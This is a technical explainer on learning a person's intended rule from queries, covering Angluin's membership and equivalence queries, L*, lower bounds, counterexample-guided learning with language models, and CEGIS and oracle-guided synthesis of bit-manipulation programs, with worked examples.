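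Abouzied and colleagues restrict the query to a language they call qhorn, in which a query is a list of requirements that the box must all meet. One type of requirement is that at least one chocolate has certain properties. The other is that every chocolate with certain properties also has another one, for example that every sugar-free chocolate is dark. This second type can also apply to all the chocolates, as in "every chocolate is dark". It always includes a guarantee that the box contains at least one chocolate with all the properties it mentions, such as one that is both sugar-free and dark. Otherwise, an empty box would satisfy a customer who asked for only sugar-free chocolates.

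This language is still too broad, although it looks ordinary. Suppose the customer requires every chocolate to have certain properties, and to have either all or none of the rest. The software knows that her query has this form, but not which properties belong to which group. There are 2^n ways to divide the n properties. A box that contains only chocolates with every property is acceptable under all of these divisions. If the software adds one other kind of chocolate, the box is acceptable only if the properties this chocolate lacks are exactly those in the all-or-none group. If it adds two or more other kinds, the box is never acceptable. As with the hidden string, each useful box therefore fits exactly one division, and the customer may refuse 2^n − 1 boxes before the software knows what she wants.

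### Two restrictions that make the query learnable

In qhorn-1, the narrowest version, each property has only one role in the query, either as part of a condition or as the thing required. No property can appear in two different conditions, but several requirements may share the same condition. Abouzied and colleagues prove that O(n log n) questions are enough, so the number grows at most in proportion to n log n. There are about 2^(n log n) queries of this kind, so by the counting bound, no method can do much better. For 20 properties, n log₂ n is about 86.

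The algorithm first finds which properties the customer ever insists on, and then searches for the conditions under which she insists on them. Suppose the properties are dark, sugar-free, nuts and filling, and she wants every sugar-free chocolate to be dark. Every box in this part of the search contains one chocolate with all four properties. That chocolate meets every requirement of the "at least one" type, so her answer depends on the other chocolate in the box.

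| Second chocolate | Her answer | What the software can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Has everything except being dark | no | She insists on dark chocolate, at least under some condition |
| Has none of the four properties | yes | There is a condition, and this chocolate does not meet it |
| Is sugar-free and has none of the others | no | The condition does not involve nuts or filling, so it must be "sugar-free" |

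The software also asks about chocolates that lack only nuts, only filling or only the sugar-free property. She accepts all three, so dark is the only property she ever insists on. With more properties, the software tests half of the possible conditions at once, as in binary search, and needs about log n questions to find each property in the condition.

The customer's work depends on the size of the boxes as well as the number of questions. To find some "at least one" requirements efficiently, the software shows her boxes with up to n different chocolates. If it limits every box to a fixed number of chocolates, it needs at least on the order of n² questions. Abouzied and colleagues expect users to make mistakes, and suggest showing them their earlier answers so that they can correct one and restart the search from there.

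A broader version, role-preserving qhorn, lets properties appear in several requirements. The only restriction is that a property that one "every" requirement insists on cannot be a condition in another. The number of questions is then

O(n^(θ+1) + k n log n)

where k is the number of requirements in the query and θ is the largest number of separate conditions that lead to the same property. If the customer wants a chocolate to be dark whenever it is sugar-free, and also whenever it has nuts, θ is at least 2. The formula is polynomial in n only if θ has a fixed limit. With 20 properties, and ignoring constant factors, the first term is 400 when θ is 1 and 160,000 when θ is 3. Abouzied and colleagues expect people's queries to have few requirements and a low θ. That is plausible, but they prove nothing about what people want, and their lower bound for finding the conditions also grows rapidly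 with θ.

### Checking a query that the user has already written

If the customer writes a role-preserving query herself, the software can check it with only O(k) questions, because the query already contains her conditions and the software doesn't have to search for them. It shows her boxes that narrowly meet or narrowly break each requirement and compares her decisions with the query's results. Any disagreement means the query is not the one she intended.

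Suppose she writes "every sugar-free chocolate is dark" and the only two properties are being sugar-free and being dark. The software shows her three boxes, each with one dark sugar-free chocolate and one other chocolate. The table shows how she would answer under each of the seven queries the restricted language allows.

| What she might mean | Other chocolate is dark, with sugar | Other is white, with sugar | Other is white, sugar-free |
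|---|---|---|---|
| Every sugar-free chocolate is dark (as written) | yes | yes | no |
| Every dark chocolate is sugar-free | no | yes | yes |
| Every chocolate is dark and sugar-free | no | no | no |
| Every chocolate is sugar-free, at least one is dark | no | no | yes |
| Every chocolate is dark, at least one is sugar-free | yes | no | no |
| At least one is dark, at least one is sugar-free | yes | yes | yes |
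| At least one is both dark and sugar-free | yes | yes | yes |

Only the written query produces "yes, yes, no". If she accepts all three boxes, her answers show that her query is wrong but not which of the last two she meant. The software has to go back to learning to find out.

Abouzied and colleagues work through a larger example with six properties and seven requirements, for which 13 boxes are enough. Learning an unrestricted query with six properties would take 2^64 questions.

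They point out that these sets of boxes resemble Goldman and Kearns's teaching sequences. To check a rule, the software has to eliminate every other rule in the class, just as a teacher must to teach it. The teaching dimension is therefore also the number of questions needed to check the hardest rule. Checking a proposed hidden string takes one question, while finding the string can take over a million. For conjunctions over 20 features, checking takes at most 21 questions. But when a rule may have one hidden exception, checking that it has none takes as many questions as learning the rule.

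Finding the smallest set of cases for a check can be difficult. Goldman and Kearns show that, for a class written out as a list, this is equivalent to minimum set cover, which is NP-hard (no known method solves every large instance efficiently). A greedy method, which always picks the case that rules out the most remaining candidates, finds a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

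### When the real intention lies outside the language

Abouzied and colleagues assume that the customer's intended query belongs to the restricted language. Without this assumption, the software could conclude very little from her answers about the three boxes in the table. Two properties define four kinds of chocolate and 16 possible boxes, counting the empty one, so there are 65,536 ways to sort the boxes into accepted and refused. Of these, 8,192 match her answers of "yes, yes, no". Only one of the 8,192 is in the restricted language, so the software concludes that it is what she wants.

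Suppose she wants any sugar-free chocolates to be dark, but would also be happy with a box that has no sugar-free chocolates. The language cannot express this natural preference, because each requirement about every chocolate of some kind also requires the box to contain at least one of that kind. She answers "yes, yes, no" to the three boxes, so the check succeeds. The query then wrongly excludes every box without sugar-free chocolates, and she may never find out that the shop had such boxes.

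The software would have exposed the problem if it had asked her about a box containing only dark chocolates with sugar. She would have accepted the box, but all seven queries in the language exclude it. An efficient learner has no reason to ask about this box, because all seven queries give the same answer.

More generally, *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (2012) shows that learning a class from membership queries is at least as hard as proving that a labeling lies outside it. So if a class is easy to learn and the person's intention lies outside it, a short list of cases can prove this, but choosing that list requires knowing what the person intends.

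Abouzied and colleagues planned to develop a way to check that a user's query is in the language. If her intention could be anything, it might match the written query on every box except one, so the software would have to show her all 2^(2^n) boxes to be certain. It could show her far fewer, with less certainty, by adding some random boxes from the shop's shelves, including ones whose answers it would otherwise assume. If a third of the shop's boxes contain no sugar-free chocolates, ten random boxes have a 98% chance of including at least one such box, and her "yes" to it would show that the query is wrong.

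## An approval rule learned with and without counterexamples

Abouzied and colleagues made their queries learnable by restricting the query language. A learner can learn a broader class of rules if the person answering does more than judge single cases. Many approval rules have the form "approve if all of these conditions hold, or all of those." Logicians call such a rule a monotone DNF ("disjunctive normal form") formula and each list of conditions a term. "Monotone" means that meeting one more condition never turns an approval into a refusal.

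Suppose the assistant knows of five conditions that might matter to the manager: the claim has a receipt, is under $100, is billable to a client, is for an advance booking, and includes no alcohol. She approves a claim if it has a receipt and is under $100, or if it is billable to a client and is for an advance booking. Alcohol makes no difference to her, but the assistant does not know that.

Angluin gave an algorithm that learns every rule of this kind from equivalence and membership queries. The assistant first proposes to approve nothing. The manager says "no" and gives a counterexample, an $80 client lunch with a receipt, no alcohol and no booking. This claim meets four of the five conditions. The assistant removes those four one at a time and asks whether she would still approve.

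| Change to the claim | Her answer | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the receipt | no | Puts the receipt back and keeps that condition |
| Raise the price to $150 | no | Restores the price and keeps "under $100" |
| Make it an internal lunch | yes | Drops "billable to a client" |
| Add alcohol as well | yes | Drops "no alcohol" |

The two remaining conditions form the first term. The assistant now proposes "approve if there is a receipt and the claim is under $100". The manager objects that she would also approve a $400 client dinner, booked in advance, with a receipt and no alcohol. The assistant asks four more questions and learns that neither the receipt nor the lack of alcohol matters here, so the second term is "a client dinner booked in advance". She accepts the third proposal, which contains both terms. The assistant has used three equivalence queries and eight membership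 queries.

Every counterexample is a claim that the manager would approve but the candidate rule rejects, because the assistant adds a term only after her answers have confirmed it. The term learned from a counterexample covers that claim, which no existing term does, so it must be new. One pass through the conditions is enough to find it, because if she refuses the lunch without a receipt, she will also refuse a claim that lacks a receipt and meets fewer of the other conditions.

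For a rule with m terms over n conditions, the algorithm therefore needs at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries. As the previous section showed, a learner can easily find a single list of conditions once it has one approved case. With several lists, it needs an approved case for each, and membership queries alone may not reveal that another list exists. The counterexamples provide these approved cases.

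### When "no" comes without a counterexample

Angluin's second theorem shows that a learner may need exponentially many questions if the person rejects proposed rules without giving counterexamples, even when the learner can also ask about single cases.

Her proof uses rules with n pairs of conditions, such as signatures from the two deputies in each of a company's 20 departments. The director approves a proposal if both deputies from any one department have signed it. She also approves it if every member of one special group, made up of one deputy from each department, has signed. The assistant knows all this except which of the 2^20 possible groups is the special one.

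Most proposals reveal nothing about the special group. Regardless of who is in the group, the director approves if both deputies from some department have signed, and refuses if no department has two signatures and at least one has none. When exactly one deputy from each department has signed, she approves only if the signers are exactly the special group. Learning this ordinary-looking rule therefore requires the assistant to search for a hidden string again.

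Proposing a complete rule with a guessed group doesn't help, because a "no" without a counterexample rules out only that group. An adversary can therefore answer so that each question eliminates at most one possibility. In general, with 2n conditions and n + 1 terms, the learner needs at least 2^n − 1 queries. The same proof works for any N rules if the set of approved cases shared by two rules is the same for every pair. A case outside this set is then approved by at most one rule, so the learner needs at least N − 1 queries.

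The table compares this minimum with the most that Angluin's algorithm needs when each "no" includes a counterexample.

| n | Equivalence queries, with counterexamples | Membership queries, with counterexamples | Total queries, without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | at most 7 | at most 60 | at least 31 |
| 10 | at most 12 | at most 220 | at least 1,023 |
| 20 | at most 22 | at most 840 | at least 1,048,575 |
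| 30 | at most 32 | at most 1,860 | at least 1,073,741,823 |

The learner without counterexamples has a head start in this comparison, since it already knows everything about the rule except the special group. With the same knowledge, a learner that received counterexamples would need only one. It could guess the rule without the special group, and the only possible counterexample would be a proposal signed by exactly that group.

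A counterexample that the candidate rule wrongly approves would not help, because it shows only that one guessed group was wrong. The theorem also covers learners that can ask whether the director would approve everything a candidate approves and, if she would not, see a proposal it wrongly approves. The learner needs to see a proposal that the director would approve and its candidate refuses.

### Pass/fail verdicts on a whole program

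A test suite that reports only "failed" answers a restricted equivalence query, and so does a client who sends back a draft without comment. The theorem shows that such verdicts can be almost useless for learning what the person wants, even when the intended rule is short and the learner can also ask about individual cases. But this is a worst-case result. A coding agent usually starts with strong expectations about what a program should do, and if these lead it to the intended program within its first few attempts, pass/fail verdicts are enough.

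Feedback on unfinished work can make a similar difference. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) considers algorithms that must generate a string of D zeros and ones that satisfies a constraint, using a language model they can only query. Without a verifier for partial strings, some of these tasks require at least 2^(D−1) queries on average, even when the constraint is very simple.

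A reviewer who explains a rejection may also make the learner's task much easier. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) proves that, in some environments, learning from comments can be exponentially more efficient than learning from a reward alone. The guarantee assumes that the comments are unbiased, that the learner can interpret them, and that the true hypothesis is among the learner's candidates.

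### Rules about sequences

Angluin's better-known algorithm, L*, uses the same two types of query to learn rules that a finite automaton can apply to sequences. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the sequence according to the state it ends in.

Suppose a log records each time somebody takes a shared laptop (T) or returns it (R). An auditor accepts a log if Ts and Rs alternate, starting with T, and the laptop is back at the end. An automaton needs three states for this rule: the laptop is in, the laptop is out, or the log contains an error.

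L* keeps the answers it receives in a table. Each row is a sequence and each column is a possible continuation. Two sequences lead to the same state if no continuation makes the auditor accept one and reject the other. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) describes the table in detail.

The learner's first queries show that the auditor accepts the empty log and rejects both T and R. These answers don't distinguish T from R, so the learner proposes a two-state automaton that treats them alike. The auditor accepts TR, so this automaton also accepts RR, in which somebody returns the laptop twice without taking it. She gives RR as a counterexample. It shows that adding a return to T produces a different answer from adding one to R, so the learner adds "one more return" as a column.

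| Log so far | As it stands | With one more return | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | accept | reject | Laptop in |
| T | reject | accept | Laptop out |
| R | reject | reject | Error |

Each longer log in the learner's table matches one of these three rows, and these matches determine how the automaton moves between states. For example, TT has the same row as R, so a second removal leads to the error state. The second proposal is correct. The learner has used two equivalence queries and 13 membership queries.

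If the smallest correct automaton has n states, L* needs at most n equivalence queries, because each counterexample reveals at least one new state. Its running time is polynomial in n and the length of the longest counterexample.

Mascherbauer and Aichernig proved the algorithm correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. If all counterexamples are genuine, the learner always halts, and its automaton is no larger than the smallest correct one. For the automaton to be correct, the teacher must also confirm only correct candidates. If the auditor had accepted the two-state automaton, the learner would have stopped with a rule that accepts RR.

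### Why L* needs both types of query

Membership queries alone are not enough to learn automata efficiently, because an automaton with only n + 2 states can accept a single hidden string of length n. Angluin (1990) proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that equivalence queries alone are not enough either, even with counterexamples.

She constructed a class in which each string has n blocks of 2n bits. Each rule picks one position in the first half of every block and requires the bit there to match the bit n places later. There are n^n such rules, and all of them accept a string if the second half of every block repeats the first.

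An automaton would need exponentially many states to check for these repetitions exactly. So if n is large enough, a candidate of polynomial size makes one of two mistakes. It may reject a string that every rule accepts, and the adversary can return that string without eliminating any rule. Otherwise it accepts some string in which the two halves of every block differ in more than a quarter of their positions. At most a fraction (3/4)^n of the rules accept that string, which is less than one in 1.7 million for n = 50, so nearly all the rules remain when the adversary returns it with the label "no".

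Membership queries make the same class easy to learn. The learner takes a string in which all the halves match, changes one bit in the first half of a block, and asks about the result. The answer is "no" only if the rule depends on that position. For n = 50, the learner can check every position with 2,500 questions.

### Counterexamples for language models

Language models can also use counterexamples, though they don't follow L*. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) had models learn regular expressions, formulas that describe the same sets of strings as finite automata. In one condition, the model saw random strings with correct labels. In another, it proposed an expression, received counterexamples and tried again. A third condition added prompts to reflect on each mistake and a loop to repair expressions that didn't fit the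 examples. The main experiments used the open-weight model GPT-oss-120B.

| Hardest group of expressions | Random labeled strings | Counterexamples | Counterexamples, reflection and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple syntax | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Extended syntax | 38.9% | 68.5% | 74.1% |

Most of the improvement came with the counterexamples, but these were more informative than the ones in Angluin's model. Each was a pattern covering many strings with the same error, such as any digit in a certain place. When Liu and colleagues gave the model single strings instead, success on simple expressions of medium difficulty fell from 85.7% to 47.6%, even with reflection and repair. Results also depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 85.7% of the hardest group of simple expressions with the full method.

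### Who could answer an equivalence query?

The teacher in this experiment was a program that had the correct expression and could compute where the model's expression differed from it. A checker with a complete formal specification can do something similar, and the program synthesis method CEGIS relies on this. Few people could work out where a model's expression differs from what they intend.

Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025) call answering equivalence queries "almost always infeasible" in practice, even for software, in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*. Running a program on one input shows whether it accepts that input, but no single run shows that a model of the program is right about all inputs. The usual substitute is to run many systematically chosen tests, as *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025)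 describes.

Many programs that read structured input report where they stopped reading, which shows whether a rejected input was unfinished or already had an error that no continuation could fix. Fernando and colleagues also modified L* to use this information and proved that the modified version always makes fewer queries than the original for a broad class of languages, including most practical ones.

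The assistant can also collect counterexamples over time by deciding claims as they arrive and having the manager correct it whenever she disagrees. Each correction is a counterexample to its current rule, and she never has to review a written policy. *Lower Bound Methods and Separation Results for On-Line Learning Models* (Maass and Turan, 1992) describes a result by Nick Littlestone that the worst-case number of mistakes for the best online learner equals the worst-case number of counterexamples for the best learner using equivalence queries, provided that both learners may use the same candidate rules.

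This arrangement limits the total number of mistakes but not when they happen. After a year without corrections, the assistant may have the right rule, or the claim that would expose its mistake may not have arrived yet. The manager also has to notice every mistake.

### Random tests instead of a verdict

When nobody can judge a whole rule, the learner can accept a candidate after enough random tests, as the expense assistant did with its 90 checks. Angluin calculated how many tests it needs if it may propose several candidates. In place of the i-th equivalence query, it draws

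q_i = ⌈(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)⌉

random cases with correct labels. A candidate that is wrong on more than a share ε of cases passes all these tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^(q_i), which is no more than δ/2^i. Since δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 and so on add up to δ, the total risk of accepting a bad candidate is at most δ, however many candidates the learner proposes.

With ε and δ both at 1%, the first candidate requires 530 tests and the 22nd requires 1,986. Learning the rule about the deputies took at most 22 equivalence queries, so replacing them with random tests would take at most 27,679 labeled proposals. That is far fewer than the 1,048,575 queries the learner needs without counterexamples, but random testing guarantees only an approximately correct rule.

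Suppose each of the 40 deputies signs half of all proposals, independently and at random. Then only about one proposal in a trillion has exactly the special group's signatures, so the learner will almost certainly never see one. Its rule will therefore omit the special group, and if the director created that group for emergencies, the assistant will refuse emergency proposals signed only by that group.

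The learner may also miss more ordinary terms. Once it has found 19 of the 20 departments, its rule is wrong on only about one proposal in 950, because most proposals that the last department could approve also have both signatures from another department. There is a 14% chance that all 1,847 tests at this stage agree with the rule and the learner stops without finding the last department. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) points out that the algorithm can also stop too early when learning automata, because every test agrees with a wrong candidate.

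### Proposing the majority vote

The number of equivalence queries also depends on which candidates the learner proposes. Maass and Turan illustrate this with rules like the spending limit. Suppose the assistant always proposes the lowest limit that fits the answers so far. The manager can object each time with a claim for one cent more, and the assistant may need 1,048,575 counterexamples for the range in the earlier example. If it instead proposes the middle of the remaining range, as in binary search, its proposals still fit all the answers so far, but it needs at most 20 counterexamples.

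The learner in the previous section used membership queries to check the majority vote of the version space. This vote extends binary search to every finite class. If the learner can propose the vote as a whole rule, each counterexample eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner needs at most log₂ N equivalence queries for N rules and no membership queries. In the example with the deputies, the majority vote is the rule without the special group, because only one candidate rule treats any given group as special. A single counterexample therefore reveals the group.

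The vote is sometimes easy to calculate, as Angluin shows for conjunctions, which are rules with a single list of required features. The learner's first candidate requires every feature to be both present and absent, such as a receipt and no receipt, so it approves no claims. Each counterexample is a claim that the person approves, and the learner deletes every requirement that this claim breaks. With 20 features, the learner needs at most 41 equivalence queries, compared with over a million membership queries when it has no approved claim to start from.

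But the majority vote of rules in a class may not belong to that class. In Angluin's class of automata, the majority vote has no small automaton, even though each rule has one. Her result can therefore hold even though log₂ N counterexamples would be enough for a learner that could also propose rules outside the class.

A person may also be unable to make sense of the majority vote. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, give the example of learning how somebody ranks options. Suppose three rankings of A, B and C remain: A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The majority vote is therefore circular, so it isn't a ranking. A user could still correct one of its comparisons, but couldn't use it as a ranking in the meantime.

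### Less hostile counterexamples

The worst-case results assume that counterexamples may be as unhelpful as possible. But *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* shows that equivalence queries alone are enough to learn automata efficiently if the teacher always gives the first counterexample in a fixed alphabetical order.

Braverman and colleagues study a broader condition they call symmetry. The choice of counterexample may depend on what the learner's candidate and the intended rule are, but not on which is which. Choosing a random case on which the two rules disagree meets this condition, and so does choosing the simplest such case.

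When the learner proposes a string other than the hidden one, its rule and the intended rule disagree only on those two strings. A hostile teacher always returns the proposed string, which eliminates just one candidate, so the learner may need up to a million proposals. If the teacher instead picks one of the two at random, it returns the hidden string half the time, and the learner needs about three proposals on average.

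The number of queries under this condition depends on the Littlestone dimension d of the class, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force a learner to make. The opponent shows the learner one case at a time and says that each prediction is wrong, which it may do as long as some rule in the class fits all the answers given so far. The dimension is 1 for the hidden string and 20 for the 1,048,576 spending limits.

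Braverman and colleagues prove that, for any finite class and any symmetric way of choosing counterexamples, some learner that proposes only rules from the class needs an expected number of equivalence queries at most proportional to d. They also prove that, for every class, there is a symmetric way of choosing counterexamples under which no learner can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

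The proof takes a counterexample, on which the candidate and the intended rule disagree, and divides the version space into rules that agree with the candidate on this case and rules that agree with the intended rule. The two parts cannot both have dimension d. If they did, the opponent could start with this case and then force d further mistakes whichever answer it gave, so the dimension of the whole would have been at least d + 1. Because the choice of counterexample is symmetric, the learner can choose its candidates at random so that the dimension falls with probability at least one half each time. The dimension can fall only d times, so learning takes about 2d queries on average. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) had already established this for random counterexamples.

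The learner in this proof must know how the teacher chooses counterexamples, which is a strong assumption when the teachers are users of a deployed product. Symmetry may also fail, for example when a manager audits only the claims the assistant approved and so never sees a wrong refusal.

Users often flag a mistake without correcting it. For yes/no rules this loses no information, since the other answer must be right. But suppose the assistant assigns each claim to one of k budgets, and the manager marks an assignment as wrong without naming the right budget. Braverman and colleagues prove that the expected number of queries is at most proportional to d · k · log k, and that some classes require this many. The factor k · log k is a small constant with two budgets, but it is in the hundreds with 100. A chatbot can give an enormous number of different replies, so a thumbs-down without a correction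 may rule out very little.

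## A bit-manipulating program built from examples and a checker

In program synthesis, a computer can find the counterexamples. A synthesis tool writes a program to meet a person's requirements, and a checker searches for an input on which the program fails. The person has in mind a function that gives an output for each input. This function still fits the definition of an intended rule, because each pair of input and output can be labeled "yes" if it is correct and "no" if it isn't.

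The example in this section is a small task from low-level programming, switching off the rightmost run of 1s in a binary number. For instance, 10110 should become 10000, and 01011 should become 01000. Seshia's lecture *Formal Inductive Synthesis* (2016) shows two programs that do this. The obvious one goes through the digits one by one from the right, while the other has four steps and no loop.

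1. Subtract 1 from x.
2. Combine the result with x using OR, which gives a 1 wherever either number has a 1.
3. Add 1.
4. Combine the result with x using AND, which gives a 1 only where both numbers have a 1.

For 10110, these steps produce 10101, 10111, 11000 and 10000. The first two steps extend the run of 1s to the right end. Adding 1 clears the run and carries a 1 into the next place, and the AND removes that extra 1. The full program is ((x OR (x − 1)) + 1) AND x. It is faster than the loop, but most programmers would struggle to invent it.

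### Filling in the blanks

Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, describes a system called Sketch, in which a programmer writes part of a program and leaves blanks for the tool to fill. The programmer also says what the program should do, for example by supplying a slow version that is known to be correct. Someone who half remembers the trick might write

((x OR (x + ?)) + ?) AND x

and supply the loop as the slow version. With five-bit numbers, each blank can hold any of 32 constants, so there are 1,024 ways to fill both. Five-bit arithmetic wraps around, which means that adding 31 has the same effect as subtracting 1.

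Sketch fills the blanks by counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), starting from one random input.

1. The synthesizer finds constants that give the right output on every example collected so far.
2. The checker looks for an input on which the completed program and the slow version disagree.
3. If it finds one, that input becomes a new example and the synthesizer tries again. If it finds none, the program is finished.

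The table shows one way this could go if the first example is 01011.

| Constants in the blanks | Counterexample | Program's output | Right output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 00010 | 00010 | 00000 |
| −1 and −3 | 00100 | 00100 | 00000 |
| −1 and 1 | none | | |

The third program is correct, but the examples alone do not show this. After three examples, 32 of the 1,024 fillings still fit, and only two of them are right for every five-bit number. The synthesizer happened to pick one of those two. If it had picked one of the other 30, the checker would have rejected that program too, and the loop would have continued. A learner with a reliable checker can therefore stop while many wrong candidates still fit the examples, because the checker's approval rules them out.

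CEGIS depends on the hypothesis, which Solar-Lezama calls empirical, that a small set of inputs is enough to determine the solution for most sketches. In one sketch of the AES cipher, the tool found more than 1,024 constants of 32 bits each after analyzing only 600 candidates. There are at least 2^32,768 ways to choose those constants, and 600 yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2^600 of them. The tool needed so few candidates because the slow version supplies a complete output for each counterexample.

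Solar-Lezama notes that some sketches violate the hypothesis and force the tool to go through every possible input. The hidden string example does this if the checker always returns the guessed string as the counterexample.

### When nobody can write the specification

Sometimes there is no slow version to compare with. A specification in formal logic is hard to write even for this small task, because it has to describe where the run starts and ends and what happens to every digit on either side. Yet almost anyone can say what 01011 should become. Security analysts face a similar problem with malware whose code is deliberately obscured, which they can run on any input but cannot easily analyze.

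*Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) describes a tool for these situations. The tool needs an oracle that gives the right output for any input the tool chooses, and a library of components such as AND, OR and "add 1". A program uses each component in the library once, so the user lists a component twice if the program might need it twice. *Towards Automated System Synthesis Using SCIDUCTION* (Jha, 2011) explains the method in full.

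1. The tool asks the oracle for the right output on one random input.
2. It finds a program, built from the library, that fits all the examples so far.
3. It looks for a second program that also fits them all, and for a distinguishing input, on which the two programs give different outputs.
4. If it finds both, it asks the oracle about that input, adds the answer to its examples and returns to step 2.
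5. If it finds no such pair, every program that still fits computes the same function, so the questions stop.

Each answer eliminates at least one of the two programs, since they cannot both be right. Wason's students could have used the same strategy by thinking of two rules that fitted all their triples and testing a triple on which the rules differed.

The tool describes a program by a set of integers that encode which line each component is on and where its inputs come from. An SMT solver, a general-purpose program that finds values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions, then searches for suitable integers. The tool therefore doesn't have to list all the candidates.

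A simpler task shows what the solver searches through. In *Component-based Synthesis Applied to Bitvector Programs*, Gulwani, Jha and colleagues consider a program that switches off only the rightmost 1 in its input x, using just "subtract 1" and AND. These two components make six programs, which compute only three different functions: x, x − 1, and x AND (x − 1). For the input 01100, these give 01100, 01011 and 01000. The oracle answers 01000, so one question identifies the function.

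The original task, with its longer run of 1s, took seven questions. In the run that Jha describes, the first input was 01011. The tool found that (x + 1) AND (x − 1) and (x + 1) AND x both give the right output, 01000, but give different outputs for 00000. The oracle's answer for 00000 eliminated the first formula. The second took longer to eliminate because it is right for every odd number and leaves every even number unchanged. It gave the right outputs for 00101 and 01111 but the wrong one for 00110. After two more questions, about 01100 and 01010, only the correct function was left.

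### How many inputs the tool needed

Jha tested the method on 22 bit-manipulating tasks from *Hacker's Delight*, a book of such tricks. The tool systematically varied the last two digits in its first few inputs, then searched for distinguishing inputs. It needed between 3 and 13 inputs per task. With purely random inputs, it needed between 5 and 25 on 21 of the tasks and did not finish the other within an hour. For the rightmost run of 1s, it needed 7 inputs with the first approach and 13 with random inputs.

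The difference was greatest on a fragment modeled on the MyDoom worm. The fragment returns a different email command for each of the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, and nothing for any other 32-bit number. A random input has about a one in a billion chance of being one of these four, and the version of the tool that chose inputs at random ran out of time. With distinguishing inputs, the tool needed five questions.

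Jha took the components from the statements in the disguised code, which compares its input with 0, 1, 2 and 3. The candidate programs therefore differed on exactly these inputs. The solver could find them, even though the task looks like the hidden string problem, which no learner can solve efficiently with membership queries. If a disguised program had a secret input that appeared in no component, looking for disagreements among the candidates would not reveal it.

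Ahmed and Shamsi describe a related problem in hardware research, recovering the secret key bits of a circuit by querying a working version of it. They extend the problem to circuits with random inputs that the learner can neither control nor observe.

### What an output costs in yes/no questions

Seven questions were enough partly because the oracle's answers can carry much more information than a "yes" or "no". A five-bit output can provide up to five bits of information, and a 32-bit output up to 32.

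A person who could say only "yes" or "no" could still reveal an output one digit at a time, by answering questions such as "is the third digit of the output a 1?" The seven outputs would then take 35 questions for five-bit numbers, or 224 for 32-bit numbers.

Some of these extra queries are unavoidable because of the counting bound. Gulwani and colleagues estimate that their tool's larger tasks involve about 20^10 possible programs. If these all computed different functions, a learner would need at least 44 yes/no answers to identify the right one, while two 32-bit outputs could in principle be enough.

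Often a person can only judge a complete output, for example by saying whether 01000 is right for the input 01011. A learner with no expectations might then need up to 31 guesses to find one five-bit output. If it has two candidate programs and an input on which they differ, it can instead ask whether the first program's output is right. A "yes" eliminates the second program and a "no" eliminates the first. But a "no" does not reveal the right output, which might have eliminated the second program too.

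### When the library is too small

The method assumes that the library can express the intended program. *Sciduction* (2012) explains that if the library cannot, the tool may either report that no program fits the examples or return an incorrect program that fits all of them.

Both outcomes can occur with the library that has only "subtract 1" and AND. Suppose the user wants to switch off the whole rightmost run of 1s, which none of the three functions built from this library can do. If the first input is 01100, the right output is 00000. None of the functions gives this, so the tool reports that its components are insufficient. If the first input is 01010, the right output is 01000, and x AND (x − 1) fits because the run is only one digit long. No other function fits, so the tool stops asking questions after one answer and ends up with the wrong program.

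Of the 32 possible first inputs, 15 immediately expose the problem and eight lead to the wrong program. The other nine leave two functions, and which of these outcomes follows depends on the second input. If the first input is chosen at random, and any second input is chosen at random from those on which the two functions differ, the tool ends up with the wrong program about 41% of the time, even though the oracle never makes a mistake and the tool has eliminated every alternative available to it.

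When only one function is left, Jha's full procedure adds a safeguard by asking a second oracle whether the finished program is correct. This is a restricted equivalence query, and a "no" shows that the whole library is inadequate, because no other candidate remains. But the query requires someone who can judge the whole program, and the method was designed for cases where that is difficult.

In Jha's experiments, the standard library was too small for 13 of the 22 tasks. The tool detected this without the second oracle, because no programs were left that fitted the examples. Jha concludes that, without such an oracle, users can treat the one remaining program as correct "for all practical purposes". That may be reasonable when each answer is a long number, which a wrong program is unlikely to match by chance. Yes/no answers provide much weaker protection, because a wrong rule is more likely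 to match by chance when there are only two possible answers.

### One framework for different oracles

*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes these methods as conversations between a learner and an oracle. The methods differ in what the learner may ask.

| Method | What the oracle provides |
|---|---|
| Angluin's L* | Judgments of single cases, and counterexamples to wrong candidates |
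| CEGIS | Correct examples, and counterexamples when it can find them |
| Distinguishing inputs | Correct examples, judgments of single cases, inputs that separate two candidates, and sometimes a final verdict |

The oracle can have several parts. In the last method, a solver finds the distinguishing inputs, so the person only has to answer questions about single cases. Jha and Seshia point out that learning theory usually treats the oracle as given, while people who build synthesis tools can choose or design it.

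They also prove that a learner needs at least as many examples as the teaching dimension of the class, which is the number of labeled cases a helpful teacher needs to single out the hardest rule. The argument for membership queries also applies to examples from any source.

This bound holds for a learner that continues until only one rule fits its examples, as in the method with distinguishing inputs. A learner whose checker can confirm a correct rule may stop sooner. For a rule with at most one hidden exception among 2^n cases, the teaching dimension is 2^n. But if the learner proposes the ordinary rule first, a reliable checker will either confirm it or return the exception, so the learner needs at most one counterexample.

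Jha takes the small number of inputs in the experiments as a sign that bit-manipulating programs have a small teaching dimension. The experiments show only that the 22 programs tested have short teaching sequences. The teaching dimension depends on the hardest program in the class, which may not have been among the 22.

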